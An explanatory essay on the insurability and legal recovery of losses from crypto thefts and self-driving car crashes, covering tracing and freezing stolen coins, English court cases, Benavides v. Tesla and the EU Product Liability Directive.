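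ForkLog reported that losses from attacks on smart-contract platforms were low in 2025, although the value of the assets on those platforms rose. Better code and monitoring may be making some of these risks easier to insure, even as attacks on exchange employees become more costly.

### Could one update crash a whole fleet?

Self-driving cars can also have correlated losses. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but thousands of robotaxis may run the same software, so a fault in one is often present in all of them. In Jang's data, about 99% of the crash records had the same software version label. The label is broad and may cover smaller updates, but the figure still shows that insurers have little variety to pool.

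Self-driving cars have already shown shared faults. In July 2026 the head of the American road safety regulator told self-driving car companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Shepardson, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles*, 2026). Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta after floods confused its cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

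An operator can limit the damage from a bad software update by withdrawing its self-driving cars after the first few crashes. It has some time to do this because the update raises each car's chance of crashing in certain situations, so the crashes don't all happen at once. The operator can also release an update to a few cars first. By contrast, a thief who gains control of a cryptocurrency exchange's withdrawals can take billions of dollars before anyone reacts.

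The worst case for cars is a hacker who makes many of them crash at once. The losses would then share a cause and come from a deliberate attack, which would put the insurer in a position much more like a crypto insurer's. This hasn't happened, so the robotaxi claims record doesn't help insurers price the risk. A motor insurer that covers many cars from one manufacturer would therefore be unwise to conclude from the good record so far that a very bad year is impossible.

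### Small crypto losses may be quite insurable

Thefts from individuals look more like car crashes. Fortune reports that Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025. ForkLog puts the losses at $713 million, down from $1.5 billion a year earlier. The average was therefore about $4,500:

$713 million ÷ 158,000 ≈ $4,500

If thefts were independent, an insurer that covered 10,000 wallets, each with a 1% chance of theft, would face the same 10% spread as the motor insurer. But one software flaw could empty many wallets at once, so the insurer would have to avoid covering too many people who use the same wallet software.

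Small custodians may also be insurable if the insurer caps each payment. Suppose it covers 200 firms for up to $5 million each, and each has a 2% chance of losing the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $20 million, with a spread of about 50%. That is five times the motor insurer's spread but about half the spread for the 20 exchanges. The main difficulty is insuring the largest exchanges, where many people keep their crypto.

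### Who buys insurance, and how careful are they afterwards?

Even a large pool of small risks can fail if the insurer can't tell who is careful, because the people who most expect a loss are the most eager to buy insurance. This is called adverse selection. Suppose half of the 20 exchanges have a 2% chance of a theft each year and the other half 8%, and the insurer can't tell them apart. For $50 million of cover, it has to charge each exchange at least $2.5 million a year. The careful exchanges expect to lose only $1 million a year, so some will decline to buy. If they all decline, the insurer has to charge the rest at least $4 million.

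Motor insurers have two good defences against this. The law makes nearly everyone buy liability cover, so safe drivers can't simply go without it, and insurers can check each driver's record. But these records are far from complete. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes go unreported, partly because drivers want to avoid higher premiums.

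A driver's record is of little use to insurers once software does the driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact* (Odom, 2025) explains that insurers often set one price for a company's whole fleet, but may have to assess highly automated vehicles individually. They would then need to know what each car is running. APCIA (2026), another American insurers' association, wants insurers to be able to identify a vehicle's driving systems and software. Without that information, insurers would charge the same for a car with a poor system as for one with a good system.

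Crypto thefts are harder to insure than crashes because customers choose whether to buy coverage, and an exchange's security is difficult to judge from outside. Insurers can inspect that security before they sell a policy, but attackers may change their methods within the year.

Moral hazard arises after a policy is sold, when insured people take less care because somebody else will bear part of the loss. It is fairly mild among human drivers, since insurance doesn't protect them from injury or prosecution, and a crash usually raises their premium. A related problem is that people let their attention drift while a partly automated car drives. They do this because they trust the system too much, and would probably do it without insurance, so it is mostly not moral hazard.

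With driverless taxis, the people whose care matters most work for the company that develops or operates the cars. If that company has generous insurance, it might test an update less thoroughly, though it would still risk its licence and reputation. An insurer can counter this by setting a deductible and by raising the premium after a bad update.

An exchange insured against theft may likewise spend less on security. Insurers respond by setting deductibles and requiring safeguards, which they can tighten at renewal. Peter Hardy, an insurance lawyer at Reed Smith quoted by Claims Journal, expects that if investigators find a specific flaw behind the Binance theft, insurers will require their other customers to fix it. This could prevent some thefts, which is a benefit of involving insurers even when their coverage limits are low.

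Individual owners are harder to insure because theft can be hard to distinguish from fraud. An owner could send insured coins to another wallet they secretly control and report them stolen. The ledger would show the transfer, but not who owns the second wallet. A motorist can stage a crash too, but has to damage a real car and often needs other people to lie. A crypto insurer would need to investigate suspicious claims, but the average loss is about $4,500, so a thorough investigation could easily cost more than the claim.

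## Can stolen or mis-sent crypto be recovered?

Stolen crypto can sometimes be recovered, mostly when it reaches a company that can freeze it and will obey a court. An insurer that has paid the claim, or an owner without insurance, has to trace the coins, reach someone who can freeze them, prove ownership, get a court order and enforce it. The attempt can fail at any step, and thieves move much faster than courts. After a car crash, an insurer that has paid can usually work out whom to pursue.

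The High Court's *Wilden v Person Unknown* (2026) gives dates and costs for these steps. Stephen Wilden, a German businessman, had bought bitcoin on a platform that later closed. In December 2025 a fraudster using the name Brian Smith phoned him and offered to recover it. By late January Wilden had lost his life savings, because Smith had persuaded him to buy about 32.5 more bitcoin, worth nearly €2.6 million, and send them to wallets that Smith controlled.

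### Tracing the coins

Anyone can read a public blockchain, so the first stage of tracing is often easy. Wilden's investigators followed 49 transfers from his exchange accounts to Smith's wallets, and from there to HTX, an exchange formerly called Huobi. They finished their report on 15 March 2026, seven weeks after Smith locked Wilden out.

Thieves make stolen crypto harder to trace by swapping it for other assets and moving it between blockchains. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) found that this was the main laundering route in the first half of 2026. Investigators can often match what goes into a swap with what comes out, but each extra chain slows them down. Mixers are harder to trace through because they pool deposits from many people and pay them out to new addresses, so outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

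In about 76% of hacks in 2025, the thieves had moved funds before anyone reported the theft publicly, according to Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026). Global Ledger, where Sypalo and Syrotin work, sells blockchain tracing software.

In the first half of 2026, victims or investigators took an average of 17.7 hours to disclose a hack. The first identifiable deposit at a mixer or a crypto business, such as an exchange, came 75.5 hours after that. The total time from hack to deposit was about 93 hours, up from 88 hours a year earlier. Sypalo and Syrotin fairly present the longer gap after disclosure as progress for defenders, but about four-fifths of the increase comes from earlier disclosure, and only the rest from thieves taking longer.

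An average of four days also doesn't show how fast the quickest cases are. Global Ledger's *How Fast Is Crypto Laundered?* (2025) found that in roughly one in four hacks in the first half of 2025, thieves finished laundering the proceeds before the public heard about the hack.

### Finding someone who can freeze them

Tracing shows where the coins are but doesn't stop anyone from moving them. An exchange can lock a customer's account, and a stablecoin's issuer can usually block an address. But if a thief keeps bitcoin or ether in a private wallet, normally nobody can freeze it.

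As a result, a lot of stolen money remains visible to anyone who looks. About half of what thieves took in 2025 was still unspent when Global Ledger compiled its figures. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* describes a study of 60 attacks in which Blockaid, a security firm, found $287 million that investigators could track but nobody could freeze. The owners' best hope is that the thieves eventually try to cash out through an exchange that cooperates.

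Even a company that can freeze stolen tokens may decline to do so. In April 2026 thieves took about $271 million from Drift Protocol, a trading platform. Circle refused to freeze the stolen USDC, its dollar stablecoin, without a court order or a request from law enforcement. Its competitor Tether put up $127.5 million to help repay Drift's users, Sypalo and Syrotin report. The thieves kept what they had stolen, and Tether's money came to less than half of the loss.

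### Why it matters whether crypto is property

A freeze gives the owner time, but the owner still has to show a right to the coins. If crypto weren't property, a victim would mostly be left with a claim for money against the thief, who is often unknown or out of reach. An owner of property can claim the thing itself from whoever now has it, unless that person bought it in good faith and without knowing of the theft. The owner also doesn't have to share the property with the thief's creditors.

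English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. A "thing in possession" is a physical object, such as a bicycle. A "thing in action" is a right that the holder can enforce only by suing, such as a debt. A bitcoin is neither, because it has no physical form and nobody owes the holder anything.

An insurer brought the High Court case *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020) after paying a hacker's ransom in bitcoin. The hacker had encrypted the computer systems of a company the insurer covered in October 2019. The insurer agreed to pay $950,000 and sent 109.25 bitcoin. It then traced 96 of them, or 88%, to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex.

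The judge, Mr Justice Bryan, decided that bitcoin met the usual test for property because it is definable, identifiable and transferable, and has some permanence. He did not read the older cases as limiting property to the two traditional classes. In December 2019 he granted an injunction over the 96 bitcoin and ordered the exchange's operators to help identify who held them.

The insurer relied mainly on its own ownership of the bitcoin, which it had bought with its own money. It had also taken over its customer's rights, as an insurer does in an ordinary recovery claim. An insurer that reimburses a customer for stolen coins would have to rely on the customer's rights.

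The insurer won on the question of property but got no payment from Bitfinex. It had argued that Bitfinex should pay damages even though the exchange had received the bitcoin innocently. In January 2021 it dropped that claim and agreed to reimburse Bitfinex's legal costs of well over £100,000, according to Mondo Visione's *UK Insurer Walks Away From High-Profile Litigation Against Bitfinex* (2021). This account comes from Bitfinex's side and doesn't cover whether the insurer recovered anything from the person who held the coins.

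*AA* was an early ruling on an urgent application, and a higher court could have disagreed with it. The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* removes most of that doubt. Its one operative sentence allows a thing to be property even if it belongs to neither of the traditional classes. The Act took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025 and closely follows the Law Commission's recommendations. It doesn't declare bitcoin or any other particular asset to be property, so the courts still decide that case by case. Ledger Insights' *England enacts law recognizing digital assets as property* notes that some digital assets won't qualify.

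Property status can also affect what the owner gets back. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a ruling in which the court awarded ordinary money in place of some stolen USDC and said this made no practical difference, because USDC tracks the dollar. It could make a large difference with bitcoin, because an owner who gets the same coins back keeps any rise in price since the theft, while an award of money may not include it. Burges Salmon adds that the structure of bitcoin transactions can make specific coins identifiable.

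### When other people's money is in the same wallet

When a thief puts a victim's tokens into a wallet that already holds other people's and then pays some out, somebody has to decide whose tokens left. Fabrizio D'Aloia lost on this question in the High Court case *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024).

D'Aloia alleged that fraudsters had taken about £2.5 million from him in two stablecoins. He settled with Binance and went to trial against Bitkub, a Thai exchange, arguing that 46,291 of his USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin, had ended up in a wallet there. His expert's route ran through another wallet, with these movements on 17 and 18 February 2022:

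| Movement | USDT |
|---|---|
| Starting balance | about 781,000 |
| Paid in, said to include D'Aloia's money | 183,000 |
| Paid out | 18,731 |
| Paid in | 5,433 |
| Paid out | 31,000 |
| Paid in | 500,000 |
| Paid out, said to include D'Aloia's money | 400,000 |

The expert said he had used "first in, first out", a rule from an 1816 case that treats the oldest money in an account as the first to leave. When the last payment went out, the wallet still held most of its starting balance:

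781,000 − 18,731 − 31,000 ≈ 731,000

On that rule, all 400,000 came from money that was there before D'Aloia's arrived. Under a proportional rule, each payment out would draw on everything in the wallet in proportion. The 183,000 would then make up about 12% of the balance by the end, and so about 49,000 of the last payment. Only part of that 49,000 would have been D'Aloia's.

The judge was willing to consider non-traditional methods if they treated innocent victims alike and were supported by proper evidence. But the expert had described one method and used another, matching each payment in with the next payment out that was at least as large. The judge therefore found that D'Aloia had not shown that any of his money reached Bitkub.

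Better tracing evidence might have changed the outcome for D'Aloia, because the judge held that Bitkub couldn't have relied on having acted in good faith. Bitkub had noticed suspicious activity on the account and repeatedly let the customer break its withdrawal limits. There was some evidence that Tether kept records that could distinguish individual tokens even in a mixed wallet, but nobody had put those records before the court. The judgment came two and a half years after the transfers.

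Wilden could face the same problem. Smith had pooled Wilden's bitcoin with other coins, so HTX received slightly more than Wilden had lost. Wilden's investigators used a "last in, first out" method to trace the coins. The High Court accepted their report at an early hearing, where Wilden needed only a good arguable case and nobody appeared to oppose him. An opponent at trial might challenge the method.

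### Getting an order

English courts will make orders against unidentified people. To get an order freezing a defendant's assets, the claimant must show a good arguable case and a real risk that the defendant will otherwise put the assets out of reach, and the judge must think the order fair. Courts can also order an exchange to disclose who controls an account. In October 2022, a change in the court rules allowed English courts to send these disclosure orders to companies abroad. Before then it was unclear whether they could, so the judge in *AA* postponed that part of the insurer's application.

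The claimant has to notify the defendant. Wilden could email Smith and HTX. In other cases, Burges Salmon reports, courts have let claimants send notice to the thief's blockchain address as a short message or a token.

Courts can act quickly once the papers are ready. Wilden got his first orders two days after the date of the tracing report, but 50 days after Smith disappeared. In *AA* the injunction came about nine weeks after the ransom demand. Most of the delay probably comes from finding investigators and lawyers and preparing the evidence.

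These steps cost Wilden £60,994, and his case hadn't reached trial. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance of recovering the full loss. To justify spending that much, the loss would have to be at least:

£60,994 ÷ 0.10 ≈ £610,000

The average theft from a personal wallet in 2025 was about $4,500, so a lawsuit makes no financial sense for most individual victims, even if the law is on their side. An insurer with many similar claims could spread the cost of investigators across them, but would still have to choose its cases carefully.

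### Enforcing it

HTX ignored the order and sent Wilden's lawyers stock replies, one of which told Wilden to contact the police. In June 2026 the judge renewed the orders and made HTX's owner liable, along with Smith, for Wilden's legal costs. Those costs may be as hard to collect as the bitcoin. The owner is a Panamanian company, and Britain's financial regulator, which is suing that company, says HTX hides who controls it.

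An exchange that wants a licence in a country has a strong reason to obey that country's courts, but a thief or an unlicensed exchange may have none, so calling a freezing order "worldwide" is somewhat misleading. After the October 2026 theft, Binance obtained a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order from the Abu Dhabi courts, and 18 companies, including Circle, reportedly had to keep stolen tokens locked. The order is useful because those companies have businesses to protect. It can't make North Korea hand over a private key, and Sypalo and Syrotin attribute 45% of the value stolen in the first half of 2026 to four North Korean attacks.

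Victims sometimes recover more by bargaining with the thief. In three thefts in that period, from Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance, the attackers kept about 10% as a "bounty" and returned the rest within weeks, which is far more than most victims recover by suing. But bargaining rewards theft, and it works only with thieves who worry about getting caught or can't easily launder the money.

### Recovering assets by changing the software

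Some blockchain programs have administrators who can change the code. If stolen assets are in such a program, the administrators may be able to move them without the thief's key.

The largest early example followed the theft of about $320 million in ether from Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains, in February 2022. Jump Crypto, the trading firm behind Wormhole, replaced the money. The thief later deposited some of the stolen assets in smart contracts managed through a platform called Oasis. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis to retrieve them. The thief still controlled the private key, but Oasis had administrative access that let it alter the contracts and take the assets out. It recovered assets worth roughly $225 million, although the net gain was smaller because the thief had borrowed against them.

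In April 2026, Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze $71 million in stolen crypto without a court order. The money was part of about $292 million that thieves took from Kelp DAO, a platform that lets people earn returns on ether. Arbitrum's Security Council, an elected group with emergency powers, temporarily changed a core contract, used it to send the $71 million from the thieves' address to one they couldn't use, and then undid the change. Sypalo and Syrotin describe this as the first intervention of its kind. In July the money was still frozen, pending a decision by Arbitrum's token holders.

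Several parties may claim the same frozen assets. If everyone who lost money in the Kelp DAO theft had an equal claim to the $71 million, each would get about 24 cents on the dollar. English courts take this approach when innocent people's money ends up in one fund, although a "first in, first out" rule can favour some victims over others. The thief's creditors may also claim the assets. If investigators blamed North Korea for a theft, for example, someone with an unpaid court judgment against North Korea could ask for the frozen coins. The victims would answer that a thief doesn't own what it has stolen, but that argument works only if the coins were the victims' property to begin with and the victims can still identify them.

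### A power to reverse is also a power to seize

A council that can move a thief's assets can also move anyone else's. Brooks (2026) raises this objection in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, about the council's second rescue, which recovered $30 million from the Binance theft. Many people use a blockchain so that no bank or official can take their money. If a small group has emergency powers, a government could order it to use them against a dissident, or a hacker could steal enough members' keys to use them against everybody.

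Defenders of the council can reply that it had these powers before either theft, so anyone who held assets on Arbitrum was already relying on its members to be honest and keep their keys safe. If the members had refused to act, users would have carried the same risk without the benefit. This is a good argument for using an existing power, but a weaker one for adding such a power to a network that has managed without it, because each use makes the next demand harder to refuse.

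Bitcoin has no council that can reverse a theft. Reversing one on a network like this means persuading most of its operators to adopt new software. Most of Ethereum's operators did this in 2016 after a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, but those who objected kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. Operators seem unlikely to agree to such a change for an ordinary victim.

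The objection is much stronger against a permanent transfer than against a short freeze. A wrongful freeze of a few days can hurt someone who needs to sell, but it leaves their property intact. A freeze also has to happen before the thief moves the money. In Blockaid's study, thieves moved it in a median of 17 minutes, while Wilden took 50 days to get an order. Circle's policy in the Drift case protects customers well against wrongful freezes, but in a fast theft it amounts to refusing most requests until it is too late.

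A sensible compromise would let an issuer or council freeze assets briefly on strong evidence, but require a court's approval to keep them frozen or hand them to someone else. Courts give the accused holder a chance to respond, and English courts make the claimant promise to pay for any harm if the order turns out to be wrong. That promise can be weak protection, since the judge accepted Wilden's although he had little money left to honour it. Arbitrum also separates the two decisions, with its council freezing assets and its token holders deciding whether to release them. By early December, a vote on returning 8,426 ether and other tokens to Binance had reached its quorum. But a popular or wealthy claimant may do better in such a vote than an obscure one.

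### Payments sent by mistake

A mistaken payment is much easier to recover if the sender knows who received it. In May 2021 the exchange Crypto.com meant to refund A$100 to Thevamanogari Manivel, a customer in Melbourne. An employee entered an account number in the amount field, and the company paid out about A$10.5 million. It didn't notice until an audit seven months later. By then Manivel had moved most of the money and spent A$1.35 million on a house in her sister's name.

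Crypto.com's Australian company sued in *Foris GFS Australia v Manivel*. The Supreme Court of Victoria froze the accounts in February 2022. When the sister didn't defend the claim, the court ordered the sale of the house and repayment of the A$1.35 million with interest. The legal basis was unjust enrichment, which requires people to return a benefit they have no right to keep. Crypto.com didn't have to prove that the sister had acted dishonestly.

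Although the case involved a crypto company, the refund was in Australian dollars and went through a bank. The court could identify the recipient, freeze bank accounts and order the sale of a house. The same claim is available for mis-sent crypto, and the judge in *D'Aloia* recognised payment by mistake as a ground for unjust enrichment, but whether the sender can recover the crypto in practice depends on the address it was sent to.

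If the saver who typed in the wrong address sent the deposit to an exchange customer, the exchange knows who received it. It may contact the customer voluntarily, and a court can order it to disclose the customer's name. If the address belongs to a private wallet, the saver can do little except send a message and hope the owner returns the money. If nobody has the key to that address, the money can't be recovered, even with a court order.

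### How much comes back

Estimates of the share of stolen crypto that owners recover range from under 1% to about 11%:

| Sample | Value stolen | Value returned | Hacks with any recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Ledger, first half of 2025 | $3.01 billion | 4.6% | 5 of 119 |
| Global Ledger, all of 2025 | $4.04 billion | 6.5% | not given |
| Global Ledger, first half of 2026 | $1.32 billion | 10.9% | 16 of 224 |
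| Blockaid, 60 attacks | $1.18 billion | 0.8% | not given |

Global Ledger divides the value returned by the value stolen in publicly disclosed hacks, and it measures frozen funds separately. For 2025, it found that companies had frozen 9.5% of the stolen funds, according to a news report reposted by the exchange MEXC, so much of the frozen money had not yet been returned.

One theft explains much of the rise in the share of stolen funds recovered, from 4.6% to 10.9%. Bybit lost $1.5 billion, half of the total stolen in the first half of 2025. Victims recovered 4.6% of that total, or about $138 million. If none of this was Bybit's, the recovery rate for the other hacks was already about 9%. The share of hacks with any recovery also rose, from 4.2% to 7.1%, but there were so few recoveries that the increase could easily be chance.

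Blockaid's figure of about $9 million is harder to reconcile with the others. Global Ledger's 2026 figures put the amount at about $143 million. The two firms studied different sets of attacks and may also define "returned" differently. The $71 million that Arbitrum's council froze after the Kelp DAO theft would be about half of Global Ledger's total, if the firm included it.

These figures are a poor guide to an individual's chances. They give most weight to the largest thefts, where the victim is usually a company that can hire investigators within hours and call the stablecoin issuers directly. They also mostly leave out frauds like the one against Wilden, in which the victim sends the coins willingly and may not notice the fraud for weeks. Some recoveries come years later, so the rates for recent thefts may still rise. For now, even on Global Ledger's best figures, victims recovered nothing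 in about 93% of hacks.

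## Do product liability laws cover software that loses money?

Most victims of crypto theft recover nothing from the thief, so they have good reason to consider suing whoever made the software. Product liability allows such a claim without proof of carelessness. The claimant has to show that the software counts as a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of damage the law recognises. For lost crypto, it is usually hardest to show that the law recognises the damage.

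### Benavides v. Tesla

A product liability claim for bodily harm can succeed even if someone else was mostly to blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but McGee still had to watch the road, so the case concerned driver assistance rather than a driverless car.

McGee had pressed the accelerator, which raised the car's speed from 45 mph, Autopilot's limit on that road, to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and didn't brake. It ran the stop sign and pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend,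 Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Before trial, the judge dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025), leaving claims of defective design and failure to warn. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs argued the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

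Florida courts use two tests for a defect. A product fails the first if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

The plaintiffs had useful evidence on both. Tesla's manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. Over three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for McGee's inattention. After a strikeout, McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

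In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Exlitem's *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash* gives the compensatory damages as $35 million for Benavides's mother, $24 million for her father and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed its share of the total, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim:

$35 million + $24 million + $70 million = $129 million

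$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $42.6 million

$42.6 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla doesn't have to pay McGee's share, about $86 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most states, a driver who was 67% to blame and sued for their own injuries would get nothing, according to the same article. The same rule could defeat a claim by a crypto user who had ignored a clear warning.

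The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

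The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that verdicts like this one discourage companies from adding safety features. It also points out that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard. That is a fair objection to the braking feature, but a weaker one to limiting where drivers could use Autopilot, because Tesla had already decided which roads were suitable and only needed to enforce its own advice.

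The plaintiffs in *Benavides* persuaded a jury that software should guard against predictable human mistakes, even if the user has read a warning. The user who swapped $50.4 million of tokens for about $36,000 could likewise argue that the software should have refused the trade, even if the user had ticked a box to confirm it. But the *Benavides* jury awarded compensation for a death and a serious injury, whereas the crypto user lost only money.

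### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. The new directive settles a long-running dispute over whether software is a product by defining it as one, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A developer counts as a manufacturer and is liable for damage that a defect causes, even if the developer was not at fault.

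The Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, describe "mere source code" as information and not a product. The Directive also doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer who posts the text of a smart contract online has therefore probably not supplied a product, but one who runs a working version as a business probably has.

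Software is commercial if the supplier charges a price for it or, in most cases, takes personal data in return. A free lending program that collects a small fee from each borrower will be harder to classify. It looks commercial, but its developers might argue that the fee goes to a treasury they don't own. If a company builds volunteers' code into a wallet that it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that code.

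The Directive doesn't cover services as such, so an exchange that loses customers' coins could argue that it sold custody, not a product. But the Directive does cover a digital service that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer controls that service. One example in the recitals is live traffic data for a navigation system. The price feed that undervalued a token on Aave was similar, and a court could well treat such a feed as a component of the lending program.

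A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A security weakness can be a defect, and a hacker's part in the loss doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. This may be the most valuable rule for victims of crypto theft, because it lets them pursue the manufacturer when they can't find the thief. A court can still reduce the compensation if the victim was careless, for instance by not installing a security update.

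The manufacturer can't avoid this liability through its terms of service. A warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and under the recitals, a user's lapse in concentration is foreseeable. McGee's dropped phone would probably count as such a lapse.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates within its control, or from a missing safety update. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, explains this by the principle that liability should follow control. When a car drives itself, control passes from the driver to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer should bear the cost of accidents.

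Motor insurers benefit from this too, because the Directive lets an insurer that has paid a victim bring the victim's claim. A German insurer could sue over faulty downloaded software more easily than a British insurer, which still has to rely on the 1987 statute. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, though member states can remove that defence for some products.

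### Proving a defect inside someone else's software

A claimant often can't see how the software works. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets.

The court must presume that the product was defective if:

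- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving the case even after disclosure need only show that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

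*Benavides* shows why a penalty for withholding evidence could matter. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. Those plaintiffs could afford an expert to find the data. Under the Directive, a claimant who couldn't afford an expert might still win if the court found that the company had failed to hand over evidence it had.

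These rules would help more with an exchange's internal systems, or with an AI agent whose developer keeps its records private, than with a smart contract. Anyone can already inspect a smart contract's program and transactions on the blockchain.

### Damaged property, destroyed data or just lost money?

The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death or personal injury, damage to or destruction of property, and destruction or corruption of data. Recital 24 adds that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. An exchange such as Bybit therefore couldn't use the Directive to claim for its own losses, even if defective software from a supplier had let the thieves in. An individual would have to show that the loss was one of the three listed kinds of damage.

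Suppose a faulty update to a wallet app erases the only copy of the private key to coins worth €40,000. The key is data, and the Directive covers "all material losses" that result from destroyed data, so the owner could claim the €40,000. If a specialist could restore the key for €2,000, the claim would be for about €2,000. If the owner could restore it from a backup for free, there would be no loss to claim.

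The app's maker would reply that the coins are still on the ledger and still belong to the owner, so the real loss is financial. This argument seems weak, since the recital excludes financial loss only when it occurs alone, and here it results from a kind of damage on the list. The maker would have a stronger argument that the owner was careless to keep only one copy of the key. It could also check whether the owner used the wallet for work, because the recitals exclude data used for work even part of the time. A freelancer who took payments through the same wallet might get nothing.

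If a security flaw lets a thief copy the key and take the coins, the owner still has the key, so the data hasn't been destroyed. The recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data. The ledger isn't corrupted either, because it correctly records that the coins moved.

The owner would have to argue that theft counts as damage to property. English law can treat bitcoin as property, but that doesn't bind courts in the EU, and the Directive doesn't define "property". Even if a court accepted that the coins were property, the defendant could argue that they were undamaged and that someone else now had them.

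The owner has reasonable arguments. The Directive is meant to protect people's property, and an owner who can never get a coin back is no better off than if someone had destroyed it. The recitals specifically mention hackers who exploit a security weakness. Under the recitals, a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, can also be defective if it fails to do so, and a wallet is largely meant to protect coins.

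A legislature that wanted to cover stolen property could have added "loss" to "damage" and "destruction", so the defendant seems to have the better argument on the text. The owner's case would be stronger if a bug had sent the coins to an address for which nobody has a key, because nobody could use them again. The case would be weaker if the bug were in the token itself, since the Directive excludes damage to the defective product.

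If a program sells someone's tokens for far too little, the tokens pass to the buyer undamaged, and the owner's only loss is the shortfall in price. This is the clearest example of pure economic loss, and that would probably defeat a product liability claim by the Aave borrowers, even though the software error in their case was unusually easy to prove. They could argue that the program took their property without a valid reason, but that is closer to a claim in contract or unjust enrichment than to one for damaged property.

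A person who became seriously depressed after losing their savings might have a claim for personal injury, which includes medically recognised psychological harm. They could claim for treatment and lost wages, but not for the savings, because losing the savings caused the illness rather than resulting from it.

No court has yet decided these questions under the new Directive, because it applies only to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The published text gave the date as 9 December, but the EU has corrected it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the 1985 law, which didn't cover lost data. A substantial update may count as a new product and bring older software under the new rules.

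### How many countries have adopted it?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many seem likely to be late. The first country adopted its law around the start of the year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of the 27 states had published draft bills.

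France and Spain hadn't started implementing the EU's Product Liability Directive by the end of 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. Austria had not yet published a draft when Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) described its progress. At least one state has finished, and more probably have since, but it would be surprising if all 27 met the deadline.

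Until a country adopts the Directive into national law, claimants there generally can't enforce it against a private company. National courts should interpret existing law to fit the Directive where they can. Claimants may also be able to seek compensation from the state for its delay, though this is a poor substitute for a claim against a wallet company.

### The American economic loss rule

American law reaches a similar result through the economic loss rule, which in product liability bars a tort claim when a product has damaged only itself or caused only financial loss. The Supreme Court applied the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where faulty turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves, so the companies that had chartered the ships had to rely on their contracts.

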